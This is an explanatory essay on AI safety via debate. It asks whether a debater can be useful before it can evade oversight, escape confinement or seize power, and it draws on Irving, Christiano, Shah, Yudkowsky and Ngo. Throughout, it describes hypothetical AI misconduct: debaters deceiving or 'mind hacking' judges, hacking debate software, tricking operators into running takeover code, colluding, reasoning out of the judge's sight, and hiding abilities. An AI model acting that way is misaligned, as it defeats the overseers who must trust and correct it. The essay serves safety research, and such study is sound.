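# Can an AI be good enough at debate to be useful without being able to escape oversight or seize power?

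## What is being asked: debate, its dangers and two thresholds

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who knows less about the subject than either system, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts to train the systems, or to decide whether to trust an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

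Debate needs debaters that know much more than the judge, since a debater that knew less would have little to contribute. But a system that is far more capable than its judge might also be able to persuade the judge to do something disastrous, or break into the computers that run the debate. If every system strong enough to help is also strong enough to do these things, the people who run the debate are already relying on the good behaviour of something they cannot restrain. If helpful debaters come before dangerous ones, people can use them for a time, perhaps to prepare for the stronger systems that follow. Which case holds is a factual question about AI systems, and parts of it can be measured. The question also contains several words ("useful", "escape", "separable") that people on different sides have used in different senses.

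### How the game works

Irving and colleagues start from how hard it is for a person to give feedback. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn them by imitation. Nobody can perform certain other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but anybody can judge the result. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it with an explanation. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the examples of a system that works in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. The natural remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first one's work, but the person must then judge whether an alleged flaw is real, and the allegation may itself be flawed. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a claim that a person can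 judge.

In its simplest form the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question, which may concern a fact or a proposed action.
2. Each debater states its answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The training process rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss.

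In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a bare version of debate to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a well-known pessimist about AI. Shah says a programmer could already have written it, though very inefficiently. Two copies of one neural network give their answers at the same time and then converse. A human decides which answer is better, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that strengthens whatever earned reward) updates the network. Over many rounds, each debater shifts towards whatever wins. This is self-play, the technique by which the program AlphaZero learned Go.

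Irving and colleagues do not assign either debater the false side. Both may give the same answer, though the interesting cases are those where they differ. If training has worked, the finished system does not have to debate every time someone uses it, and users can stop after step 2 and read the answer.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday, debated by Alice and Bob. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. At each stage the judge might have thought the question settled, but a debater supplied a fact the judge had overlooked. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she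 would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

Alice and Bob leave out most of the relevant considerations. The full case for any destination is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through that tree. If both players are strong, each has chosen the branches that best serve its side, so the path they end up on is evidence about the whole tree. Go works in the same way. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but if a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two play on to the end, the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues support the analogy with results from complexity theory, which hold for idealised debaters and judges.

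### Why honest play is supposed to win

Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

They show this with a game for human players in which the debaters see a photograph and the judge does not. Each debater may say anything but can reveal only one pixel, and cannot lie about that pixel. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is arguing that the picture shows a dog, cannot admit that the green is a cat's eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to protect the last one, and eventually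 they disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals. Staff at OpenAI played the game informally and found that the honest side tended to win. Their result is weak evidence about AI debaters on hard questions, but the game makes the mechanism clear.

If the claim holds, the hope is that at a Nash equilibrium (where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that has to be tested in each setting, and they list many ways it could fail. For example, judges may believe what they want to hear, an argument may depend on concepts the judge doesn't have, or training may never come near the equilibrium. They also concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", and that their attempts to make debate less competitive seemed to make things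 worse, because debaters who could both earn reward for appearing honest could collude on a consistent pair of lies.

This argument relies on incentives, and it works only as long as the debaters have no better way to win than by arguing. Debaters have reason to be honest because an opponent can expose a lie and a judge can punish it. A debater that could take control of the judge, or of the machine that records the verdict, would no longer face that pressure. Irving and colleagues recognised this risk, and describe a strong debater that hacks the debate software from inside, so that the game stops being zero-sum and both sides win for ever.

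### Three dangers, which are different tasks

Discussions of debate often use "escape" to mean everything that might go wrong. The term covers at least three tasks that require different skills.

*Evading overseers* means getting past the people or programs that watch a system, for instance by hiding what the system is doing or by deceiving them into approving something they would otherwise have refused. This danger is the closest to debate itself, because a debater that wins with a lie has deceived one overseer on one point. Irving and colleagues also consider a more severe version, which they call a mind hack, where text manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. They doubt that a single short sentence could do this, so they suggest keeping statements short to give the other debater time to point out the attempt and win by doing so.

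*Boxing* an AI means confining it so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, monitored channel, which for a debater is the text on the judge's screen. *Leaving a box* means escaping the confined environment in which developers run the system. One way to escape is through the software, which takes skill at intrusion (breaking into computer systems). Another is to persuade the judge to help.

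*Seizing power* means gaining control over people against their will and keeping it while they resist. A program that has copied itself to an outside server has escaped, but it doesn't control anyone yet. To seize power, it would need money, hardware and plans that still work when governments and companies try to shut it down.

A 2020 forum thread, *The "AI Debate" Debate*, opens with a scenario that combines all of these. A debater tricks the operator into running some code, and the code takes over the world, replaces the operator, and settles the debate in that debater's favour. The scenario is coherent, but each step requires a further ability, and a system might be able to trick the operator but fail at everything after that. One contributor proposed splitting the loose word "misaligned" into "ambitious" and "deceitful", because preventing a takeover during a debate and preventing a judge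 from being misled might have separate solutions.

The dangers also differ in whether people could try again after a failure. The person who opened the thread was not very worried about judges failing to follow arguments far above their level, because people could notice the failure and adjust the rules, but they could not do that after a successful seizure of power. Evidence that a model can fool a judge therefore bears directly on evasion, somewhat on escaping a box through the judge, and only weakly on seizing power, so the evidence on each has to be weighed separately.

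### Capability, disposition and opportunity

A locksmith can open her neighbour's front door, but she doesn't want to, and the neighbour is home most evenings. A burglary would require ability, inclination and a chance to act. The same distinction applies to an AI system. *Capability* is what it could do if it tried. *Disposition* is what it tends to do with its abilities. *Opportunity* is what its circumstances allow, such as whether it has an internet connection and who reads its output.

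The question is first about capability. A dangerous capability is the ability to evade overseers, leave confinement or gain power over people if the system tried, whether or not it ever would. If a debater cannot cause a catastrophe, nobody has to know its inclinations, which are hard to check. A system may behave well because it is well disposed, or because it does not yet expect a bad act to succeed. Irving and colleagues make a related point about their own safeguards, that win statistics might reveal an early, clumsy attempt at a mind hack but would not help if the first successful attempt also freed the system.

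Much of the best-known optimism about debate does not depend on the AI being incapable of catastrophe, though. In the 2021 exchange, Shah granted that a system able to carry out a sufficiently large plan could also use that ability to cause an existential catastrophe. He said that none of his arguments up to then had relied on making the system unable to do so, and asked why anyone should expect it to use the ability for a bad goal. That question is about disposition, and a person could be optimistic about the answer while agreeing that useful debaters will have every dangerous capability on the list. Shah also made a claim about capability in the same exchange. He wrote that many safety methods raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal without solving it, and that they might raise it far enough. A reader who conflates the two claims will misjudge how much Shah and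 Yudkowsky disagree.

The discussion must eventually consider disposition, because debate training rewards winning and so may shape what a system tends to do. Opportunity matters from the start, since the same model can do more harm with a network connection and passwords than without them.

### Two thresholds and the window between them

The 2020 forum thread discussed the planning horizon, which is how many exchanges ahead a chatbot looks when choosing its words. The opening post argues that a chatbot that considers only the operator's next reply would almost certainly never construct a catastrophic argument. A commenter objected, and the poster agreed, that such a chatbot would be useless if it could print only one word per turn. A chatbot that plans over many exchanges might do valuable work, but it might also have reason to take over the source of its inputs. The poster therefore asked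 at what horizon the system becomes useful and at what horizon it becomes dangerous. The poster's suggested "tiptoe approach" was to start with a very short horizon and lengthen it slowly until useful work just begins to appear.

The same pair of questions applies to capability in general. The *usefulness threshold* is the level of capability at which debate starts to provide the help we want from it. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe if it tried. There is a *capability window* only if the usefulness threshold is lower than the danger threshold. The window is the range between them, in which a system can help but cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

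The usefulness threshold depends on what people want from debate. Shah imagined training that starts with theorem proving and factual questions, moves on to disputes such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and ends with questions about how to carry out a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to end the risk that someone builds a catastrophic AI. A debater that is reliable on theorems might still be hopeless on the pivotal act. A reply in the 2020 thread instead defines the threshold relative to malicious systems, so it rises as AI improves. The honest answers must be competitive with what a malicious system could produce, or the overseers are no better off than a person trying to supervise a much smarter machine directly.

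Yudkowsky suspected that optimists exploit this looseness without noticing. When asked how powerful their helpful AI is, they picture it providing recipes for advanced nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. The complaint is fair, but pessimists can make the same mistake by picturing the nanotechnology when someone has asked only for the hint. The remedy is to name the debater's task first and then ask how useful and how dangerous the same system would be. Until the task is named, the claim that there is a capability window is incomplete.

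The danger threshold also varies, depending on which catastrophe is being considered and how well people have defended against it. The poster in the 2020 thread warned that both thresholds could also vary wildly between debate topics, and thought that debating how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI might be especially risky.

Usefulness and danger are separable *in principle* if some possible system is a useful debater and lacks the dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone denies that such a system is possible. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky thinks that a very wide range of minds could be designed, but that the first powerful AI will probably not be one of the convenient ones. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the MIRI conversations, recalled that whenever he took Yudkowsky to be calling something impossible, Yudkowsky corrected him and said it was possible but extremely hard.

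Usefulness at debate and the dangerous capabilities are separable *by default* if ordinary training passes through a stage where a model is useful but not yet dangerous, without anyone aiming for it. They are separable *by design* if developers can deliberately build a useful debater that lacks the dangerous capabilities. Developers might achieve separation even if it doesn't happen by default. Separation might also happen by default in one generation of models, through luck, and disappear in the next. Separability in principle alone doesn't help a developer who has to train a model next month with existing methods.

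### An invented example

Suppose someone scores models from 0 to 100 on two skills, argument and intrusion, and training raises both scores together. In this made-up example, a debater is useful once its argument score reaches 60 and dangerous once its intrusion score reaches 70.

In the first case, the debater's intrusion score is always 20 points below its argument score. When the debater becomes useful, at an argument score of 60, its intrusion score is 40. Its intrusion score doesn't reach 70 until its argument score reaches 90, so developers have a long window, from 60 to 90, in which to use it.

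Now suppose the debater's intrusion score is always 15 points above its argument score. Its intrusion score reaches the danger threshold of 70 when its argument score is 55, which is too low for it to be useful. When its argument score reaches 60, the threshold for usefulness, its intrusion score is already 75, so the debater is never useful without also being dangerous.

In both cases, the two skills would be perfectly correlated across models. Correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, but whether a window exists depends on how high that line sits. The relevant figure is the intrusion score of a model whose argument score has just reached 60. If intrusion = argument + *c*, a model becomes dangerous when its argument score reaches 70 − *c*, so the window is 10 − *c* points wide and vanishes once *c* reaches 10. A weak correlation would not show that a window exists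 either. If intrusion scores were scattered between 75 and 95 regardless of skill at argument, the correlation would be close to zero and every debater would be dangerous.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when people change the task or improve their defences.

| Situation | Intrusion score | Useful once argument reaches | Dangerous once argument reaches | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
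| Intrusion trails | argument − 20 | 60 | 90 | 60 to 90 |
| Intrusion leads | argument + 15 | 60 | 55 | none |
| Intrusion trails, but the task is harder | argument − 20 | 95 | 90 | none |
| Intrusion leads, but defences are better (danger starts at intrusion 85) | argument + 15 | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |

In the third row, the models are the same but someone asks more of them, so the window closes. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether there is a window, because one wants help with checking computer code and the other wants a pivotal act. In the fourth row, better defences open a window where there was none. Separation by design would instead change the formula. For example, developers might hold intrusion at 40 while argument rises.

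Real cases will be messier. Each of the three dangers has its own threshold, so the window for one may have closed while another is still open. A model can also pass through a wide window quickly. If a single training run takes a model from 55 to 95 on argument, it skips a window 30 points wide, so a developer following the tiptoe approach would have to train in smaller steps or test during the run.

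The mid-2020 forum thread *The “AI Debate” Debate* and a series of written conversations that MIRI hosted in late 2021 did the most to frame the dispute. The series ended with the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky on 6–14 November, and readers on the forum LessWrong then continued the argument in the comments.

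## The case that a useful debater need not be dangerous

Most people who hold this view accept that a sufficiently capable AI could take over, but they think a debater need not be that capable to be useful. They argue that there is no known reason why skill at argument and the dangerous capabilities must emerge together. Several of the people below claim only this, and not that the two will emerge separately.

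No single author has set out the whole argument. Put together from its various holders, it has four premises:

1. AI can do work that changes the outcome at a lower level of capability than a takeover requires. The usual example is alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend.
2. Arguing well before a judge takes only some of the abilities that a takeover takes.
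3. Partial safety measures, including debate, raise the level of capability at which a failure becomes fatal.
4. Capabilities rise gradually enough that people can notice when a system has become useful and get the work done before its successors become dangerous.

The fourth premise gets the least discussion, but the argument fails without it, because a capability window that lasted only two weeks would be of little use.

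### Hard problems and limited systems

In 2021 Richard Ngo pointed out that AI had met several grand challenges with far less general systems than people had expected. People once thought chess required the highest form of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is useless for almost anything else. Go took more flexible learning, but the programs that beat the best players could not do other tasks either. He said the same of the video games StarCraft and Dota, and of predicting how proteins fold. He expected the pattern to hold until AI surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

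Ngo's claim about safety applied to every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general ones. In his corrections to Shah's summary, included in Shah and Yudkowsky, he asked Shah to drop the word "narrow". He noted that humans are general intelligences, and that general intelligence alone does not make something able to destroy the world. He also rejected a more optimistic version of his view, in which limited AI could save the world but not destroy it because people would carry out only the good plans. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

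He had a further reason to doubt that ability spreads easily from one kind of task to another. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains and diverged recently, so he thought it unlikely that humans had acquired a new kind of thinking since. He attributed the difference in ability to evolution never having optimized chimpanzees' general intelligence for things like technology. By the same reasoning, a system trained to argue might stay poor at tasks it was not trained on. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, questioned this when she read a draft. She suggested that predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Her point matters for debate because a good debater has to predict at least one part of the world, the judge, rather well.

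The record since 2021 supports Ngo's conclusion better than his reason for it. AI systems have become strong programmers and mathematicians without humans losing control of the world, which is the order he expected. But most of these systems are general language models that can draft a contract or operate a web browser as well as write a proof, so they are much less like chess programs than his examples suggest.

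Ngo also expected that catastrophe, if it came, would come mainly from systems trained by open-ended reinforcement learning to pursue results over long periods in rich environments. He thought such systems were a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. He expected systems trained on bounded tasks to arrive first and change the situation. Debate is a bounded task, so by his account systems trained for it would be among the safer ones. Yudkowsky did not expect the need for environments to cause delays, and he seems to have been the better forecaster on this point, because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on long computer tasks in which a model writes code, runs it and tries again.

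Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, called himself "reasonably compelled" by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's claim that explicit reasoning in humans evolved mainly to win arguments. Yudkowsky replied that this seemed obviously false. If the claim is true, contests of argument are a natural way to train good reasoning, and a system might become a good reasoner without any practice at acting on the world. However, humans are the only species known to have become good at arguing, and they also took over the planet, which makes the claim awkward support for optimism.

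### Many services instead of one agent

The fullest treatment of useful but limited AI is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, instead of the usual picture of a single agent with its own goals. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources and time, then stops. One translates, another designs circuits, and another looks for faults in those designs. Services can also develop new services, so the collection can improve quickly and cover almost everything people want without anyone building a unified agent that plans for the long term.

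A debate fits this scheme. One service answers a question, a second attacks the answer, and neither needs a goal that outlasts the exchange. Drexler also argued that people can prevent collusion between question-answering systems by making the systems differ from one another and giving them no shared history. Debate as Shah described it instead uses two copies of one network. Shah disliked this because a smart enough system might notice that it was playing against itself and decline to treat the game as zero-sum, though he wasn't sure the worry made sense.

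Drexler's account shows that highly capable AI does not have to be a single agent with a single plan. Whether developers will build it as separate services is a commercial decision, and so far they have found it cheaper to train one general model and use it for many tasks. A debating service built on such a model is limited in what it does during a debate, but the underlying model may be capable of much more.

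### Research help before the ability to take over

Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, gave the most specific reasons for the first premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably underestimated how useful AI would become, for alignment among other things, before it was catastrophically dangerous.

Research consists of having ideas, recognising problems with them, and proposing changes, and he expected AI to do each of these in a small way well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He saw no threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". AI would improve AI by doing research and development much as people do, gradually getting better at it, and the same systems would be available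 for safety work. Because they would also be fast and cheap to run, they could transform research while still understanding much of the world less well than humans do.

One objection is that a cunning system would hide its abilities, so people would never see the useful stage. Christiano replied that if developers keep rewarding impressive work, training selects against systems that hold back. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score, favours whatever performs well. He concluded that before anyone has an AI that can develop molecular nanotechnology, there will have been one that did something slightly less impressive.

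He applied the same reasoning to collusion between debaters. Developers can search by gradient descent until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, so the overseer does not have to rely on an AI's incentive to criticise its rival. This is a more robust hope than trusting two systems not to cooperate, though somebody must still be able to tell a compelling objection from a spurious one.

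The item in Christiano's list most relevant to debate is about persuasion. Yudkowsky appeared to expect that any AI able to carry out a pivotal act could also manipulate people so well that debates would be pointless. Christiano replied that for minds with a human-like mix of abilities, superhuman research and superhuman persuasion would arrive at about the same time, and which came first "could easily go either way". He then gave reasons to expect research to come first if developers want that. They will train the AI mainly on research and give it tools and an organisation suited to research. Many AIs will also work on research together, whereas a single system often has to manipulate people alone while trying to win a debate. He also very weakly expected AI's comparative advantage to be in research, because evolution didn't prepare humans for research and so they aren't especially good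 at it.

These reasons are good ones for a research system that happens to take part in debates, but weaker for a system that has learned mostly by debating. Such a system earns its reward by convincing a judge, so persuasion is close to the main thing it learns, and the advantage Christiano gives to research partly disappears. Developers might keep the advantage by training a model on research first and adding only a little debate. How well that works would depend on how much debate training a model needs to become an honest and effective debater.

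Christiano's list also includes several agreements with Yudkowsky, which limit how much it supports optimism. He expected AI eventually to be "wildly superhuman", with no strong technical barrier near human level and little time between weak and very strong systems. He thought AI's share of intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years, and that a catastrophe might well look like a sudden coup. He also conceded that useful AI does not remove the problem, since AIs may fail to solve alignment just as people have. He said he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. For the fourth premise, he therefore offers a window of perhaps a few years, based on his judgement as an experienced researcher.

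A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* challenges this point. The commenter accepts that progress may be gradual and predictable, but thinks the difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research on its own and is not yet much more competent than people. The commenter adds that progress could stop being gradual if someone found a way to generate much better training data through reinforcement learning and self-play. Debate is a form of self-play, so if it turned out to be an excellent way to train general reasoning, its success could shorten the period in which people hoped to use it.

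A reply in *The “AI Debate” Debate* argues that if your AI could easily kill you to win a debate, somebody else's AI has probably killed you already to take your money. Dangerous abilities would appear across the whole economy, and a debater would seldom be the first system to have them. On this view, the special danger of debate matters mainly when one developer has a very large lead or progress is very fast. The argument addresses only the risk that debate adds, not the total risk from AI, and it is weakest when a leading laboratory uses its newest model in debates before anyone else has one as capable.

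### Raising the level at which failure is fatal

Shah's argument for the third premise requires safety measures to work only until AI is capable enough to help with a pivotal act. For example, a system might write plans for people to carry out but take no action itself. To cause extinction, a hostile system would then need a plan so complicated that the people executing it never realised where it led, because somebody would notice a cruder one. This measure leaves the underlying problem in place, but it raises the danger threshold, since a system would need more intelligence to exploit the problem. Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that measures of this sort would hold up for long enough.

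Debate should add further protection, because a second system of equal skill looks for flaws in the plan. That protection holds only while the second system has reason to point out the flaws and the judge can follow its argument. Yudkowsky thought that letting an AI make plans but not carry them out achieved very little when the plans had to be strong enough to save the world.

Shah and Yudkowsky also discussed what the useful work might be. Yudkowsky demanded concrete cases, and Shah gave three kinds of assistant that could help people understand and correct neural networks:

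- One would inspect a network, run experiments on it, and give its internal parts names that people can understand. A name might be a phrase, a picture or a paragraph, depending on the part.
- Another would work out how those parts interact and rewrite the network as readable computer code.
- A third would search for inputs on which a system does something that people would rate as bad, so that developers could train against them or use them as a test.

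All three depend on deep knowledge of one subject, how a network's internal activity relates to human concepts. Shah thought it plausible that a system could have that knowledge "without being super general or consequentialist". These tasks are modest compared with designing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said such ideas had long been on his own list, but he did not expect them to avert ruin. Shah agreed that he meant this kind of technical help with neural networks, not an AI that hands over a finished theory of alignment. They disagreed more about whether this work would be enough than about whether safe systems could do it.

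Their disagreement stems from different views of how AI develops. Shah expected the rules of thumb inside networks to become "less and less shallow" gradually, until they amounted to the far-sighted planning that worries Yudkowsky. In that case, there would be many intermediate systems, some of which may be good enough to help. Shah thought Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

### A story in which plain debate is enough

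In the comments on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, the LessWrong copy of their exchange, readers asked how debate could ever lead to a good outcome, and Shah described one.

In the story, developers keep scaling up their systems. They use debate alone, without even interpretability tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a network), and do not restrict the strategies that the debaters might consider. The debaters happen to become very good at looking for arguments without coming to treat taking over the world as a way to win. This remains true until they are capable enough to do something decisive. Shah's examples were establishing a stable regime that regulates AI development, or doing alignment research better than any human and finding a solution that people can justifiably trust.

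Shah corrected some readers who took this for a plan. He called it a story in which humanity "covers itself in shame" by accepting a huge risk, say 5 per cent, with no strong justification for expecting to survive, and then survives because the facts happen to be favourable. He thought it deserved a non-trivial probability because current understanding does not rule it out, though he was not predicting it. He suspected that Yudkowsky knew, or thought he knew, something that did rule it out, and he wanted to hear it.

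When a commenter said straightforward debate had a more than 50 per cent chance of producing destructive motives, Shah replied that a 50 per cent chance of doom in his story seemed plausible. His own estimate was perhaps 30 per cent, but "very unstable". He did not reconcile these figures with the 5 per cent. They are rough expressions of doubt from someone often counted among the optimists.

The story also needs a mechanism by which a system could become much stronger without becoming dangerous. One reader objected that a person who reasons at an ordinary human level could not do either of Shah's decisive tasks, so an AI that could do them must be running a more powerful search for plans. Shah agreed about the single person. But a search can improve either by considering a wider range of plans or by finding good plans more efficiently within the same range. He found it plausible that most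 of the gains from scaling would come from efficiency, through better-tuned heuristics and intuitions. Chess programs have improved this way, finding far better moves than they did thirty years ago while still considering only chess moves. However, a chess program cannot represent actions outside the game, such as bribing its opponent, while a language model can describe them. The comparison therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that AI debaters will improve the same way.

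Shah said the resulting world would look more like Drexler's services than like a single dominant superintelligence. He also said the argument depends on a capability window, because with unlimited computing power someone could run AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans perfectly, and everyone would "die immediately".

### What one turn in a debate does not demand

The second premise compares the abilities needed to debate well with those needed to seize power. A system could have the first and still lack much of the second. But today's debaters are general language models that developers have instructed, or trained further, to argue, and these models have abilities that debate doesn't require.

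The clearest difference between what a takeover and a debate require is the ability to carry out a long plan. A takeover would require thousands of steps over weeks or months, with recovery from mistakes and from people's attempts to interfere, while a debater makes a statement and waits. Shah noted that even when the debate is about a long and dangerous plan, humans judge the reasoning rather than the outcome, so training never has to include carrying out the plan. However, a debater may still need to understand a long plan to defend or attack it, and the general models that serve as debaters may have learned to carry out long tasks when they were trained as programmers and assistants.

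A system can also take its turn in a basic debate without a browser, passwords or the ability to run code. Developers can withhold all of these, which removes the opportunity to use them but doesn't make the system any less skilled at using them. But two systems debating whether a program is safe will usually argue better if they can run it, so the most useful debates are likely to be among the first in which people give tools back.

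Keeping power against resistance requires resources such as money, computers and allies. The developer supplies everything a debater uses, and winning a debate gives it no practice at earning or holding property. The premise holds up fairly well here. General models learn a good deal about business and finance from their training text, but learning how companies raise money is very different from raising it while governments try to stop you.

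A debater also doesn't need memory between debates, since each one can start afresh. A system that forgets everything after each verdict will find it hard to pursue a scheme across many debates. Developers often give current models notes that last from one session to the next, but they can leave these out of a debater. If they train the debater on the verdicts, however, each update changes the network, so a habit that wins debates persists even though the model remembers no particular debate.

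Acting unobserved seems to be the ability that debate most clearly doesn't require, because a judge and an expert opponent see every statement. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and in a simple debate the opponent sees only the answer. Shah's preferred version would let the systems "look into each other's thoughts" and make credible claims about them, but he set it aside as not yet concrete. Without something like it, a debater can reason in private. Debate also gives it practice at choosing what to show an observer and what to leave out.

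So the debate game itself requires little of what a takeover needs, which supports the view that a useful debater need not be dangerous. But this applies mainly to a system that learned from debate alone, and much less to a model that had already learned to use tools and finish long projects. Some plans for debate start with general models of that kind. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument a developer could make for a system's safety, the debaters are superhuman AIs, so they are already powerful when the debate starts.

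The optimist could respond that developers should deliberately build the limited kind of debater. The closest proposal is Shah's bare version, in which the two systems have only ever dealt with text and learn facts about the world from human feedback. Yudkowsky said that it would lose to systems that learn by acting, and Shah replied that he "definitely" agreed it was not competitive.

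## The case that the two capabilities arrive together

The pessimists claim that any system able to do the work people hope to get from debate could also do enormous harm, because that work is so hard, not because arguing well is lethal in itself. They also claim that ordinary training has no easy way to produce one ability without the other. If they are right, the usefulness threshold lies at or above the danger threshold, and there is no capability window.

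Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have done most to develop the argument, usually about AI in general and only sometimes about debate. Much of it is in chat logs from late 2021, where Yudkowsky was answering particular people, and he asked readers not to present any of those answers as his main argument. Their arguments can be combined as follows. Work that would change the outcome requires *consequentialist planning*, which means predicting the results of actions and searching for those that best reach a goal. Training tends to find a general form of this planning, so a system could use it for harmful ends as well as useful ones. Commercial pressure also favours general planning. Debate gives a system practice in several of the skills used in deception and intrusion, and a person reads everything it writes.

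### Nonwet water

Rohin Shah once summarised Yudkowsky as thinking it plausible, though unlikely, that limited AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky rejected even "plausible". In Shah and Yudkowsky, he replies that such systems are dangerous because the work they do is powerful, even if they do it in a narrow way. He argues that if gradient descent can produce a system that does this work, it has already reached the point of producing something lethal. He compares asking for a safely weak system that performs a world-saving task to asking for "nonwet water", because he thinks the danger can't be separated from the ability to do the task.

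Yudkowsky believes something weaker than the logical impossibility the phrase suggests. Shah reminded him that he had elsewhere ranked the same idea among the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance. Shah also offered a milder wording, that AI that helps with alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous. This version is easier to defend and is the one that matters for debate.

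Yudkowsky also thinks alignment research is a more dangerous task to give an AI than most. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, the first of the 2021 conversations, his example of a pivotal act is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He says he has no plan to do this and uses it only to indicate how much power is needed. He would still rather ask a superintelligence for those machines than for a solution to alignment, because solving alignment means writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

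When Shah gave examples of AI helping with alignment, Yudkowsky sorted the possibilities into three categories. One was help with literature reviews, which he considered safe but too weak to matter. He said that if it did matter, people should already be spending at least $50 million on human help with this, and that if they can't find a good way to spend the money, they can't build the dataset to train an AI for it either.

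Researchers could use clever tricks with loss functions (the formulas that score a network during training) to translate what goes on inside a network into readable form. Yudkowsky said this had always been the plan, but he expected it to fall short. He estimated that if ideas worked at the usual rate of 5 per cent, testing 60 of his own would yield three successes. He thought success would mostly give people better evidence that their system was planning to kill them, without giving them a way to stop it. Shah disagreed that it would give them no way to stop it, because when an assistant finds inputs on which a system misbehaves, developers can train against them.

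The remaining possibility is that the AI writes a textbook from the future, with simple methods for building a robust superintelligence that work the first time. Such a textbook would be enough, but Yudkowsky argues that a system able to write it would be powerful, pivotal and unsafe, and would kill you.

The trilemma is a good test of vague claims that AI will "help", but it is weaker as a proof because it doesn't show that nothing useful lies between the tricks and the textbook. A debater that reliably found errors in other people's safety arguments would be far more useful than a literature review, without having written a textbook. Yudkowsky's own timetable also leaves a little room. He mostly expected AI to pass quickly through a strange, roughly human level before anyone could make it capable enough to destroy the world, but by "quickly" he meant in less than five years. He thought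 a system at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, and worried more about one at Einstein's level. So the argument rules out a useful but safe level of capability for people who want the textbook, but does so less clearly for people who want something smaller.

### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky sees little gain in having a system write plans but not act on them. If carrying out a plan would have no large consequences, he thinks the system is no more use for saving the world than "a very safe rock." If it would have large consequences, the system is acting on the world through the people who carry it out. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo tried to separate solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI brings about outcomes in the world,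 whatever the programmers call it in their code comments.

Reading an AI's plan before carrying it out protects people only as far as they understand it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a plan that tells its readers to email a DNA sequence to an address, wait for proteins to come back by courier, and mix them in salt water. Hardly anyone could tell what the mixture would do, even though anyone could follow the instructions.

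In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah settled on reading "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that inspecting a plan adds no safety if a hostile superintelligence wrote it. Many plans would convince the reader, and the superintelligence would choose one that also serves its own goals. Shah had at first taken the phrase to mean that any plan for building such things is dangerous, whoever wrote it, which seemed to him obviously false if the author meant well.

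Debate is supposed to help with this by having a second system attack the plan. Yudkowsky asked what happens when both debaters tell their humans that the other one's plan is murderous. Shah replied that if training generalised perfectly, a large tree of arguments should justify the good plan in terms people can understand, and the debate would explore it. Yudkowsky said he flatly disbelieved the whole scheme, partly because he did not expect language models reasoning in printed words to design interesting new things before some other kind of AI ended the world. That forecast now looks wrong, since language models do a good deal of original programming and mathematics. His question about the two accusations is still fair, because the answer depends on whether every plan worth having has a justification that people can follow.

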